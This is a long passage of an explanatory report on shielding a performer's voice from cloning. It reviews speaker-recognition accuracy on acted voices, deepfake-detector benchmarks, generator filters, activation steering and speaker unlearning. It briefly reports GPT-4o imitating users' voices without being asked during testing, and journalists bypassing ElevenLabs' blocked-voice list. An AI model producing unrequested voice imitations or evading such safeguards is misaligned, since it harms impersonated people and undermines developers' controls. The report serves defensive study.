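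But the makers of this encoder trained it on about seven million clips from commercial visual novels, a type of story-based video game, without the voice actors' consent. That makes it a strange tool for protecting performers. Kato used it only to show that training on acted speech helps, and recommends building a new encoder from recordings that actors have agreed to provide. At least 21% of the actors in the study also appear in the existing encoder's training data. This overlap explains little of the encoder's success, since its error rate was 2.1% for those actors and 2.8% for the others.

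It is harder to know whether the advantage would extend to Tilley. Kato studied one language and a group of actors drawn disproportionately from large agencies. The file names distinguished narration from dialogue but did not identify character voices, and 46% of the segments had no useful style label. ECAPA-TDNN made more mistakes on dialogue than on narration, while the voice-actor encoder made more on narration. Neither result shows how well the software would recognise a woman playing a boy.

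The study did not include the newest commercial generators either. Clones may become easier to match as they improve. When Kato tested successive versions of another generator, GPT-SoVITS, the voice-actor encoder matched 2.9% of the first version's clones to their targets and 64.2% of the fourth version's.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on other voice actors, but two studies of singers offer a comparison. In *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification*, Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2024) trained software at the streaming company Deezer to identify singers, then tested it on 377 YouTube tracks with cloned voices. Their best model identified the right singer for 80.9% of real tracks when choosing among 700 singers, but for only 33.4% of the cloned tracks when choosing among 800. Models given the whole song instead of the separated vocals identified at most 15.3% of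 the clones correctly, largely because they had learned to associate singers with their usual accompaniment.

Desblancs and colleagues also found signs that a varied career makes a singer harder to identify. When the software chose among 500 singers, it did better on those with 20 or more training tracks than on those with five to nine. Among 1,500 singers, it did worse on those with more tracks, getting 51.5% correct compared with 68.1% for those with fewer. This may be because a long catalogue can contain changes in style, mixing or the voice itself. Tilley's folk album would probably be among the easier cases, since the software did much better on folk and country than on electronic music.

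In *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025) report a more hopeful result from their work at Universal Music. They first discarded recordings that a simple detector recognised as fake, then tried to identify the singer in the rest. Discarding these recordings reduced the average equal error rate across two collections of real and cloned singing from 24.8% to 16.2%. They argue that the detector removes poor clones, which do not sound much like the singer anyway. Clones from the most recognisable generator were slightly easier to identify than real singing, with an error rate of 8.8% compared with 10.7%.

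This partly contradicts the idea that synthetic speech is always harder to attribute. But Salvi and colleagues had trained the detector on one of the two collections, so the recordings left in that collection may have been mostly real. The improvement was smaller on the other collection, from 19.2% to 15.6%. They also judged the quality of the clones through informal listening, and recommend a proper listening study.

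### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

Software can also be set to give no name when the top scores are close. Kato excluded the half of the segments in which the actor's own best score was closest to anyone else's best score. ECAPA-TDNN's error rate was 13.3% on all the segments and 4.4% on the remaining half. A platform would not have the speaker's identity, so it would have to use the gap between its top two candidates' scores instead.

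Out of 1,000 segments, the software would then decide 500 and get 22 wrong. The other 500, the hardest cases, would go to human reviewers, and the software's first choice would be wrong for about 111 of them. Reviewers may find these wrong answers persuasive. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research on face recognition in which longer lists produced closer lookalikes among the top candidates. The same should happen with voices, because the software selects candidates by how alike they sound.

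Kato recommends human review but had no listeners in the study, so nobody knows how well they would do on these clips. Human review may still help, because Afshan and colleagues found that people and software make different mistakes. Reviewers can also use evidence other than the sound, such as an upload log, a prompt or an account named after a character, which could settle a case that listening and embeddings cannot. Kato also proposes using a detector to check whether the audio is synthetic before trying to name the performer, but did not test one.

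For now, Kato considers such systems suitable for flagging audio for human review, but not for automatically removing it or imposing penalties. Desblancs and colleagues give the same warning about singers.

Kato also scored clones against one performer at a time, as software would when a performer has already come forward in a dispute. The clone's target passed the threshold 93% to 99% of the time. Another actor chosen at random passed 10.1% of the time with ECAPA-TDNN and 2.8% with the voice-actor encoder. But people who complain about a clone usually do so after hearing themselves in it, so they are not a random selection. The non-target actor whom a clone most resembled falsely matched between 8% and 43% of the time.

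## Whether clone detectors work on acted and sung voices

A similarity score cannot show that a clip is a clone, because Joan Tilley's real recordings match her voice too. Clone detectors estimate whether a machine generated the audio. They should give the same result for a clone of Tilley, a clone of her colleague and a designed voice that copies nobody. A platform acting for Tilley needs to know both that the clip is synthetic and that the voice is hers. Even then, she may have licensed the clip.

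A watermark settles the first point if the clip still has one. Otherwise somebody has to judge from the sound, and people do this badly. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which listeners recognised current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time.

### How a detector reaches its answer

Many current detectors start from a self-supervised speech model, which learns from unlabelled recordings, typically by predicting hidden parts of them. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) use one with about 600 million parameters that learned from 4.5 million hours of speech. They leave those parameters unchanged and train about seven million new ones to recognise speakers and detect traces of synthesis.

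The model has 24 layers, and each describes every short stretch of sound with 1,024 numbers. Different generators leave traces in different layers, so the detector weighs the layers against one another at each moment. It then combines the moments, giving more weight to the informative ones, and condenses the clip into 256 numbers. A classifier converts these into two scores, *g* for genuine and *f* for fake. The estimated probability that the clip is genuine is

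*p* = e^*g* / (e^*g* + e^*f*).

If *g* exceeds *f* by 2, for example, *p* is about 88%.

A second branch of the same system computes a speaker embedding and its cosine similarity, *s*, with the enrolled speaker. Farhadipour and colleagues multiply the two results to get *σ*(*s*) × *p*, where *σ*(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). The product is high only when the voice matches and the speech is genuine, which is what a bank wants when a customer logs in by voice. Tilley needs to find speech that matches her and is fake, so a system protecting her could use *σ*(*s*) × (1 − *p*) instead. In this invented example, she has enrolled only her narrating voice:

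| Clip | *s* | *p* | Login score | Clone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilley's real narration | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| A clone of her narration | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| A clone of her cartoon boy | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| A clone of a stranger | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The detector is right about all four clips, but in the speaker comparison, the clone of the boy scores only slightly higher than the clone of a stranger. Better detection would not help, because the weakness is in that comparison.

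*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes another design, in which one model sorts clips into the enrolled speaker, other speakers and synthetic speech. The three groups still overlap somewhat, especially for audio that attackers have altered to fool such systems. Kato points out that systems combining detection with speaker verification normally give a yes-or-no answer about one named speaker. A platform with a thousand enrolled actors would still have to determine which of them a clip matches.

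### Near-perfect scores on ordinary speech

The best-known test of detectors is ASVspoof 5, which uses recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks. *ASVspoof 5* (2025), the paper that documents the data, reports roughly 2,000 speakers and 32 attack algorithms, including text-to-speech systems, voice converters and filters designed to fool detectors. The detection test has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes from 16 attacks that were absent from the training data. Some clips are uncompressed, and others have passed through telephone systems, Bluetooth devices or a neural codec.

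*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' review of 53 teams' work in the 2024 challenge, concluded that many systems did well but lost accuracy on adversarial attacks and neurally compressed audio. The best entry had an equal error rate of 2.59%, compared with 29.12% for a standard baseline. This is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it flags.

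Those scores are now out of date. Selvarajan and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.14% for ARCAS 290M, a commercial detector made by their company, Neural Defend. It missed 302 fakes, wrongly flagged 219 genuine recordings and performed well against the adversarial filters. Four rival commercial systems have equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on a public leaderboard, though the leaderboard may use only part of the test set. Farhadipour and colleagues trained their system only on the data supplied with the benchmark and got 3.60%.

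Neural Defend has an interest in its own result, but the test recordings are public. A greater uncertainty is whether the company had already trained ARCAS on speech from the generators used in the 16 attacks, even though it did not tune the detector for this benchmark.

SpoofCeleb is harder in one respect, because its genuine recordings are the noisy celebrity interviews of VoxCeleb1. It has about 150,000 genuine clips of 1,251 people and 2.4 million fakes from 23 synthesis systems. Farhadipour and colleagues achieved an equal error rate of 0.03% at telling genuine clips from fake ones, compared with 0.16% for a strong earlier design. Their error rate for recognising the speaker was 3.65%. Their software was therefore much better at detecting synthesis than at recognising these celebrities, even though the celebrities were not changing their voices.

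### Audio from social media

In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 24,529 speech clips of 180 public figures, some real and some fake, from seven platforms, including TikTok, YouTube and X. The clips are in 14 languages. A clip counted as fake if its video included a statement that AI had made the audio, or if the words clearly didn't fit the speaker's known views and public role. The researchers left out doubtful cases.

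Eleven existing detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, barely better than guessing. To find out how much the training data mattered, Li and colleagues trained the same network on different collections and tested each version on three sets. These are some of the equal error rates:

| Training data | ASVspoof 2019 | Older set of English clips from YouTube | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% |
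| ASVspoof 5 | 16.91% | 14.39% | 42.89% |
| SpeechFake, a multilingual collection | 10.55% | 2.62% | 32.92% |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.79% | 3.59% | 27.65% |

The version of the detector that was almost perfect on ASVspoof 2019 did worst on ML-ITW. The version trained on noisy interviews did better but still made far too many errors for a platform to use.

ARCAS has since reduced the error rate on ML-ITW to 11.05%. At its normal setting, it caught 78.84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.26% of the genuine clips. If it did equally well on the earlier example of 10,000 clips, 100 of them clones of Tilley, it would catch 79 clones and flag about 422 genuine recordings, so five flags in six would be wrong. Lowering the threshold would catch few of the missed clones, because the detector usually scored them as almost certainly real. On a scale where 1 means fake, half of the missed fakes scored 0.007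 or less.

Detection also depends on what people do to a clip before posting it and how much of the clip is fake. When researchers played fakes through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, ARCAS's detection rate fell from 99.84% to 57.62%. In one collection, it caught 95% of clips in which at least half of the audio was fake, but only 4% of those in which less than a tenth was. A detector that classifies each file as a whole would probably miss one cloned sentence inserted into Tilley's real audiobook.

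### Generators the detector has not met

Detectors learn the traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested two detectors that had error rates of 9.07% and 8.27% on ASVspoof 5. On speech from newer systems that generate the codes of a neural codec, the rates rose to 33.09% and 31.24%. Training on the new kind of speech reduced the rates to about 10%, but versions trained only on that speech did no better than guessing on ASVspoof 5.

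Neural codecs also make it unclear what counts as fake. ASVspoof 5 still labels a genuine recording as genuine after a neural codec has compressed it. CodecFake+, another collection that Selvarajan and colleagues used, labels real speech as fake once a codec has rebuilt it. After passing through a codec, Tilley's own narration could therefore count as fake under the CodecFake+ rule, although she spoke every word. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* warns that detectors good at catching codec-based fakes may misjudge genuine speech that has passed through the same codec.

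ARCAS appears to respond to such processing more than to false content. It caught only 31.0% of recordings in which one editing program had replaced a single word, and only 36.6% of those in which another program had done so. When the entire file had also passed through the program's codec, ARCAS caught all of them.

### When the speaker acts

Most detection research has used neutral, read speech, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out. Two 2026 benchmarks include emotional speech, which is closer to acting.

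*AffectDF* (Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 21 attacks to fake the voices of people performing sentences in five emotional styles and people speaking spontaneously on podcasts. Five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had error rates between 30% and 60%. When trained on ASVspoof 5, the best of them had an error rate of 12.49%. Four of the five did worse when trained on AffectDF's own emotional fakes than when trained on ASVspoof 5, possibly because the emotional training set had only four speakers.

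The best detector in Mahapatra and colleagues' study had its highest error rate on neutral speech, at 16.25%, compared with 9.60% on angry and 7.35% on surprised speech. These figures support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that emotion stops detectors from generalising. Much of the difficulty probably comes from unfamiliar generators. Acting did not have a consistent effect either. When the same three generators imitated both acted and spontaneous speech, this detector's error rate was 13.72% on the acted clips and 23.11% on the spontaneous ones, but some other detectors did better on the spontaneous clips.

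In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) tested detectors on speech in which the emotion changes partway through, as it often does in a dramatic scene. They set each detector's threshold on clips with a steady emotion, then applied it to clips where the emotion changed. On fakes based on emotional monologues from online videos, the miss rates of all seven detectors rose by between 9.7 and 25.3 percentage points. On genuine conversations between actors, the false alarm rates of two detectors rose by between 18.6 and 24.4 points.

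The second result is worrying for Tilley, because a detector might flag her real performance when the troll she is playing loses his temper. But both of those detectors had error rates above 50% on that collection, so their false alarms are weak evidence of how a better system would behave. All seven detectors had trained on ASVspoof 2019, an old dataset. The most careful comparison used the same speakers and sentences with and without a change of emotion, and found smaller effects. Two detectors missed more fakes when the emotion changed, by 6.8 and 4.3 percentage points, but their equal error rates hardly changed.

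An equal error rate is calculated with a threshold chosen separately for each test, whereas a platform normally uses one threshold for everything. A detector can therefore keep a good benchmark score and still miss more clones of an actor's most dramatic scenes.

### Singing, with and without a band

Singing covers a wider range of pitch and loudness than speech. Many speech detectors use audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* that these higher frequencies contain useful evidence of synthesis, and that a detector using them did significantly better on singing collected online.

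Researchers have paid much more attention to clean vocals than to the songs people post online. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that 77 teams entered the clean-singing track of a 2024 challenge, while none entered the track for songs taken from websites. The best entries all combined several detectors, and the winner trained its system on several collections of singing.

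Some of what detectors learn from speech carries over to singing. The largest detector in *Alethia* (2026) was trained to spot fakes only in speech, yet its error rate on the challenge's clean singing was 10.8%. This was three percentage points lower than the error rate of a baseline trained on singing, though that baseline was only a starting point for entrants. An error rate of 10.8% is still high for a platform that receives Tilley's folk songs alongside thousands of others.

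For complete pieces of music, *Echoes* (2026) reports an average error rate of 15.06% when the detector had been trained on the generator's output and 22.33% when it had not. Without that training, the rate rose by only two or three percentage points for Suno but by ten or eleven for several other generators.

These figures come from different detectors, so they cannot show exactly how much harder singing or accompaniment makes detection. The music figures also concern pieces that are synthetic throughout, where a detector can find evidence in the drums. Tilley's problem is different because somebody could put a clone of her singing over a real guitar. Only the vocals would be fake, and the guitar may cover the traces of cloning. Separating the vocals first might help, but the separation software leaves its own traces, which could make her genuine singing look synthetic.

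### Detectors built for one person

A detector could learn how Tilley speaks instead of learning the errors that generators make. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes systems that train only on genuine recordings of one person, then check whether a new clip matches the identity it claims. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) does this separately for each speech sound. It fits a set of bell curves to how the person normally produces the sound and treats a clip as suspicious if its sounds are improbable under those curves. Because such a system doesn't train on fakes, a new generator does not automatically defeat it.

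A performer's range is a problem for this method. Suppose Tilley's profile comes from her narration, where the lowest resonance of one vowel averages 580 hertz with a standard deviation of 25. When she shortens her vocal tract to play the boy, that resonance rises to about 644 hertz. On a single bell curve, this value is only about 4% as probable as the average. A good clone of her narration might have a resonance of 585 hertz, which is 98% as probable as the average. By this measurement, the clone looks more like the real Tilley than her own performance as the boy does.

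A full profile uses many measurements, and some of them may stay the same when Tilley changes voice. The developer could also build a separate profile for the boy, but then the detector, like a voice signature, covers only voices that Tilley has supplied. The detector also cannot identify why a sound is improbable, because a clone of Tilley, a colleague speaking naturally and Tilley trying a new character might all differ from the profile.

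To test a detector of this kind properly, researchers would build it from some of a performer's voices and then give it real and cloned clips of her other voices. None of the benchmarks above does this. AffectDF comes nearest, since each of the four speakers in its acted test recordings performs in five emotional styles, and generators imitate them. But speaking angrily in one's own voice is different from voicing a character, and Mahapatra and colleagues tested general detectors, not ones built for a particular speaker. ASVspoof 5 may well include audiobook readers voicing characters, but it does not group its results by character.

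### A good score and the cartoon boy

ARCAS's 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 is fairly strong evidence that the detector would work on Tilley's narration, because the benchmark consists of people reading audiobooks. If someone clones that voice with a familiar kind of generator and posts the whole clip without much further processing, the detector will probably flag it.

There is some reason to expect it to catch a clone of the boy too. A generator may leave much the same traces whichever voice it produces, and on AffectDF the best detector did no worse on angry or surprised speech than on neutral speech. False alarms on Tilley's real performances are harder to predict, because a grown woman playing a ten-year-old sounds different from most of the genuine speech in these collections. ARCAS has already made errors on an unfamiliar kind of genuine speech. In a test of eight languages, it wrongly flagged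 22.3% of real Polish recordings but less than 5% in each of the other languages.

Tilley could ask the developer to run the detector on 300 genuine clips of the boy. If it flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate for that voice would probably be below 1%. The developer would also have to test it on clones of the boy from generators it had not trained on, then repeat both tests for the old woman, the whispering and the singing. If the detector passed, the platform could use it to identify a new clip of the boy as synthetic. Linking the clip to Tilley would still require speaker-recognition software, which often fails when actors change characters.

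## Whether generators can be made to refuse or forget a performer

A clone detector is useful only after somebody has made a clip, but developers can also try to stop a generator from producing Joan Tilley's voice at all. They can filter the text users type, check uploaded or generated audio, alter the model's internal signals as it runs, or retrain it. Suppose Tilley has given a developer recordings of only her narration, and a user then uploads a few seconds of her cartoon boy voice and asks for new lines.

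### Names and prompts

The simplest filter searches the user's prompt for names. It matters most for music generators, because their users often supply only a prompt. Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* lists "artist intent checks" among the safety filters on Google's music generator. According to AI Magazine (2026), the current version, Lyria 3, uses a star's name as "broad creative inspiration" and not as a command to clone a voice. Artlist, which offers Lyria 3 to its customers, is stricter. According to Artlist's *Lyria 3*, the company blocks any request that names a famous artist or song and tells users to describe the music instead.

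Under Google's approach, a performer has to trust that the generator takes only a genre from her name, which the musicians suing Suno dispute. She can test Artlist's rule by entering her name and seeing whether the generator produces a song.

A name filter identifies a person only by a list of names. This helps Tilley because "Joan Tilley" refers to her in all five voices, so nobody has to measure any of them. The filter never examines a voice, so it doesn't block people who sound like her, but it also doesn't block an uploaded clip of the boy.

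It cannot block a description either. OpenAI now lets any customer who builds on its models create a voice by describing it in up to 2,000 characters, which is plenty for the boy's rasp, lisp and timing. It requires a consent recording only if the customer supplies a recording to copy, so the rule does not protect a performer whose voice is only described.

### Uploaded recordings

A developer can compare each upload with a list of blocked voices. OpenAI recommended such a list in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), when a few partners were testing its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine. It argued that any broad release of such technology should come with a "no-go voice list" to prevent voices "too similar to prominent figures", but it did not report running one itself.

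ElevenLabs keeps a list of blocked voices. Its *What are No-Go Voices?* says the list covers "prominent public figures", although the company has also published a version of the policy that mentions only political figures. The list contains hundreds of voices, including those of some celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*. The company appears not to have published error rates for the list. Journalists who tested it could still clone Joe Biden's voice, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*, though ElevenLabs says it has kept expanding the safeguard.

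This kind of list defines a person much as a voice signature does, by closeness to known recordings, but it covers only famous people. ElevenLabs designed it to prevent misinformation, not to protect actors' work, so Tilley would probably have to rely on the company's written rules. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated on 9 October 2026, covers both what users submit and what they create, but someone still has to notice a breach.

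Smaller developers may have no list at all. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech generator whose only safeguard against misuse of instant clones is the user's statement of consent. Its developers have no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. They also never store speaker embeddings, which is good for their customers' privacy. But a developer that wanted to refuse Tilley's voice would have to keep a biometric record of someone who wants nothing to do with the product.

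The most useful measurements of an upload filter come from *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026), which used the generator StyleTTS2 to compare filtering with retraining. The filter compared each uploaded clip with every recording of the speakers it was supposed to block. If any similarity exceeded 0.86, it replaced the upload with a clip of somebody else.

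With one speaker blocked, the similarity between that speaker's uploads and the resulting speech fell from 0.88 to 0.63. It also fell from 0.87 to 0.63 for everyone else, because the filter was replacing their clips too. The encoder gives high similarity scores even to different people's voices, so the threshold of 0.86 was far too loose. When the unprotected generator cloned one of a group of 15 people, its output had an average similarity of 0.67 to the other 14, and of 0.91 to the closest of them.

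Lertpetchpun and colleagues took that threshold from the encoder's default settings, so a developer could do better by tuning it. They also tried a filter that was given every speaker's correct identity, and it blocked the right person while leaving everyone else's similarity at 0.87. Refusing a voice is easy once the speaker has been correctly identified, so an upload filter is limited by the accuracy of its speaker recognition.

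### Generated speech

For GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI allowed only a few voices instead of listing forbidden ones. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) announced that the model would speak only in preset voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors.

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the remedy, a classifier that checks the speech as the model generates it and stops the output if the speaker does not match the chosen preset voice. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% and 5% of its interruptions, respectively, were mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary.

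OpenAI called the deviations rare, so mistakes would probably make up a much larger share of interruptions in ordinary use than in the test. For example, if half of the English test conversations contained a deviation but only one in 1,000 real conversations did, there would be about 42 mistaken interruptions for each correct one.

A preset rule doesn't have to define Tilley, because it excludes everybody except the approved actors. It protects all five of her voices without enrolling any of them, and the user has nowhere to upload a recording of the boy. But nobody can use the product to clone a voice, including Tilley if she wants to license her own, so the rule suits an assistant better than a tool for making cartoons. OpenAI now sells cloning separately. According to its *Text to speech*, only eligible customers can use voices copied from recordings, and the actor must read a set consent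 phrase.

Users can also ask one of OpenAI's models to make a preset voice whisper, use an accent or do an impression, according to OpenAI's *Text to speech*. If a preset voice plays a raspy ten-year-old, it is still an approved voice, however much it sounds like Tilley's boy. A classifier strict enough to block that impression might also block the approved voice when it whispers. OpenAI publishes the classifier's scores by language, not by style of speech, so they do not show how it handles either case.

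### Steering the model as it runs

A developer can also accept the request but alter the model's internal processing so that the generated voice sounds less like the performer. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) describe one such method, TruS, in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*. They applied it to F5-TTS, a zero-shot generator that turns random noise into speech over a series of steps. At each step, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations.

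Lee and colleagues first ran clips from 30 other speakers through the model and averaged the activations at each layer and step. The average, *P*, stands for a voice that belongs to nobody in particular. When a user uploads a clip of someone who has opted out, the clip produces activations *X*. The software then computes

*S* = (*X* − *P*) / |*X* − *P*|,

which has a length of 1 and points from the average voice towards this speaker. It then replaces *X* with

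*X*′ = *X* − *α*(*X* · *S*)*S*.

If *α* were 1, this would remove exactly the part of *X* that lies along *S*. Lee and colleagues set *α* to 1.2, which subtracts slightly more than that.

The software measures how similar each layer's activations are to the average voice, and steers only the layers whose similarity is less than one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. Within those layers, it steers only at the steps where the similarity is lower than usual for that layer. Steering every layer reduced the resemblance slightly more for speakers from the training data, but made the words less accurate.

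Steering reduced similarity to the uploaded clip from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the model's training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. For the second group, the rate of wrongly spoken words rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. The method needs only one clip of the person and no retraining. But the steered voices kept more than 70% of their original similarity score, and there was no listening test to show whether people would still recognise the speaker.

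Lee and colleagues also tried acted speech from CREMA-D, a collection in which actors perform with different emotions, and treated ten of the actors as opted out. Similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131, while the emotion in the speech stayed almost the same. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a performer's range. But the starting similarity of 0.217 suggests that the generator had barely copied these actors to begin with, and they were expressing emotions, not playing characters with different voices.

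TruS defines a person in two ways. It uses a stored pool of speaker embeddings to determine who has opted out, then uses *S* to capture whatever distinguishes the uploaded clip from the average voice. The experiments tested only the second. Lee and colleagues assumed that the software correctly identified which speakers had opted out, so for everyone else they repeated the original model's scores. In practice, if a colleague's voice matched Tilley's stored narration, the generator would steer its output away from the colleague's own voice.

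### Why deleting the recordings is not enough

Filters and steering sit outside the trained model, and someone who downloads the model can run it without them, so researchers have looked for ways to change the model itself. The obvious way is to delete Tilley's recordings and retrain the model. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on VoiceBox, a zero-shot generator.

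Researchers trained one version of a speech generator on about 7,000 speakers and another on the same group without ten of them. Given a three-second clip of one of the ten, the first version produced speech with an average similarity to the speaker of 0.708, and the second still scored 0.687.

The uploaded clip supplies the voice, and the model needs only the general patterns of how voices differ and how those differences affect every sound. It learned those patterns from thousands of speakers, so deleting Tilley's recordings would barely change the model.

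"Forgetting" is therefore a misleading word for what these methods do. A model that copies any voice it receives has to learn an exception for Tilley, and it must in effect recognise her to apply it.

### Teaching the model to answer with another voice

Kim and colleagues call their main method Teacher-Guided Unlearning. VoiceBox, like F5-TTS, gradually turns noise into speech, predicting at each step how the sound should change. Normal training rewards it for moving the sound towards a real recording of the person in the reference clip.

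The new method keeps that target for most people and changes it for the forgotten ones. The original model, which acts as the teacher, reads the text aloud without any reference clip. Its voice then depends on the random noise it starts from, so it differs each time. The model in training receives the same text along with a clip of the forgotten speaker, and has to produce the teacher's version. In simplified form, training minimises

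*L* = *λL*(keep) + (1 − *λ*)*L*(forget),

where *L*(keep) is the average of |*u*(*x*) − *v*|² and *L*(forget) is the average of |*u*(*x̄*) − *v*|². Here *v* is the direction the model predicts, *u*(*x*) is the correct direction towards a kept speaker's real speech *x*, and *u*(*x̄*) is the direction towards the teacher's random-voice version, *x̄*. Kim and colleagues set *λ* at 0.2, and clips of forgotten speakers came up about a fifth of the time.

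The table shows the results of making VoiceBox forget ten speakers. "Pushed away" means that researchers trained the model to make its output for those speakers as different as possible from the original model's. The sample-guided version, a simpler method by the same team, used real clips of other people as targets.

| Version of the model | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Wrong words, forgotten speakers |
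|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without their recordings | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

For comparison, real clips of two different people had an average similarity of 0.09, and two clips of the same person averaged 0.66. Pushing the model away from a voice seems to have worked mainly by making it produce noise, while the teacher-guided model still produced clear speech. Twenty-five listeners rated how closely that speech resembled the forgotten speakers, and gave it an average of 1.28 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original model.

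The replacement voice has to vary because users might learn to reverse a fixed change. To measure this, Kim and colleagues generated each test sentence twice, once with the forgotten speaker's clip and once with no clip at all. They converted the two speaker embeddings into probability distributions, *A* and *B*, and took their average, *M*. With *D* as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, the score is

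1 − average of ½[*D*(*A*, *M*) + *D*(*B*, *M*)].

A score of 1 would mean that giving the model the forgotten speaker's clip affected the voice no more than giving it no clip. The teacher-guided model scored 0.871, but the original model, which had not been trained to forget anyone, already scored 0.846. This leaves a narrow range for measuring forgetting, so the similarity scores are easier to interpret.

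These results hold for one style of speech, audiobook reading. The researchers used about 15 minutes of each person's reading to train the model to forget that person, then tested it with another five minutes from the same reader. Some readers may have put on voices for dialogue, but the study did not separate those passages.

Kim and colleagues examined how well the models could still copy people who sounded similar to a forgotten speaker. They selected clips from kept speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to at least one clip from a forgotten speaker. The teacher-guided model copied these people nearly as well as the original did, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.637, while the sample-guided model scored only 0.411. The teacher-guided result is encouraging for Tilley's colleagues. However, three-quarters of the pairs of clips from the same person scored above 0.57, so a cut-off of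 0.40 includes many people whom nobody would confuse with the forgotten speaker. A harder test would use colleagues who play the same kind of boy.

The method also worked much less well on another generator, F5-TTS. Lee and colleagues' version for that generator needed 430 hours of training on two graphics processors and reduced similarity to the forgotten speakers only from 0.657 to 0.510.

### When the next performer asks

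Performers will opt out at different times. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the teacher-guided method to make VoiceBox forget one audiobook reader, and that reader's similarity score dropped from 0.721 to 0.164. When they then made it forget a second reader, the first reader's score rose back to 0.612.

The second round of training included many clips that trained the model to keep copying voices, and none that trained it to make an exception for the first reader. Including her clips again would solve the problem, but the developer would have to keep the recordings of everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

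Kim, Kang and colleagues avoid this by recording the directions in which the model's parameters moved when it forgot earlier speakers. They then remove any movement along those directions from each new change *δ*, replacing it with *δ* − *UUᵀδ*, where the columns of the matrix *U* contain the recorded directions. They also train only the parameters that matter most for the new speaker. After three requests, all three speakers had scores below 0.18, and their scores were still below 0.2 after five. Each request took 3.5 hours of computing instead of 29.

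Forgetting made the model worse at copying other speakers. After three requests, its similarity to people it was supposed to copy had fallen from 0.649 to 0.557, a much larger drop than in the 2025 study. The study also used only audiobook readers, and its main results average over the kept speakers, so they do not show whether similarity fell more for those who resembled a forgotten reader.

### From one speaker to a hundred

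Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested what happens as the list of speakers to forget gets longer. They retrained the part of StyleTTS2 that produces *z*, a numerical description of the voice. Half of the time, they replaced a kept speaker's reference clip with a forgotten speaker's but left the target unchanged, so the model learned to produce a kept speaker's voice when given a forgotten speaker's clip.

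They took the target either from the original model's output or directly from a recording of the kept speaker. They also tried adding a penalty to the second version. When the reference clip came from a forgotten speaker, training then minimised

|*z* − *r*|² + max(0, |*z* − *r*|² − |*z* − *n*|² + 0.3),

where *r* describes the kept speaker's voice and *n* describes a forgotten speaker's. The penalty disappears once *z* is closer to *r* than to *n* by a margin of 0.3.

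In each cell below, the first number is the average similarity for kept speakers, which should stay high, and the second is the average for forgotten speakers, which should fall.

| Method | 1 forgotten | 15 forgotten | 100 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Filter with a threshold of 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Filter given each speaker's identity | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
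| Retrained on the original model's output | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Retrained on recordings | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| Retrained on recordings, with penalty | 0.87 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.72 |

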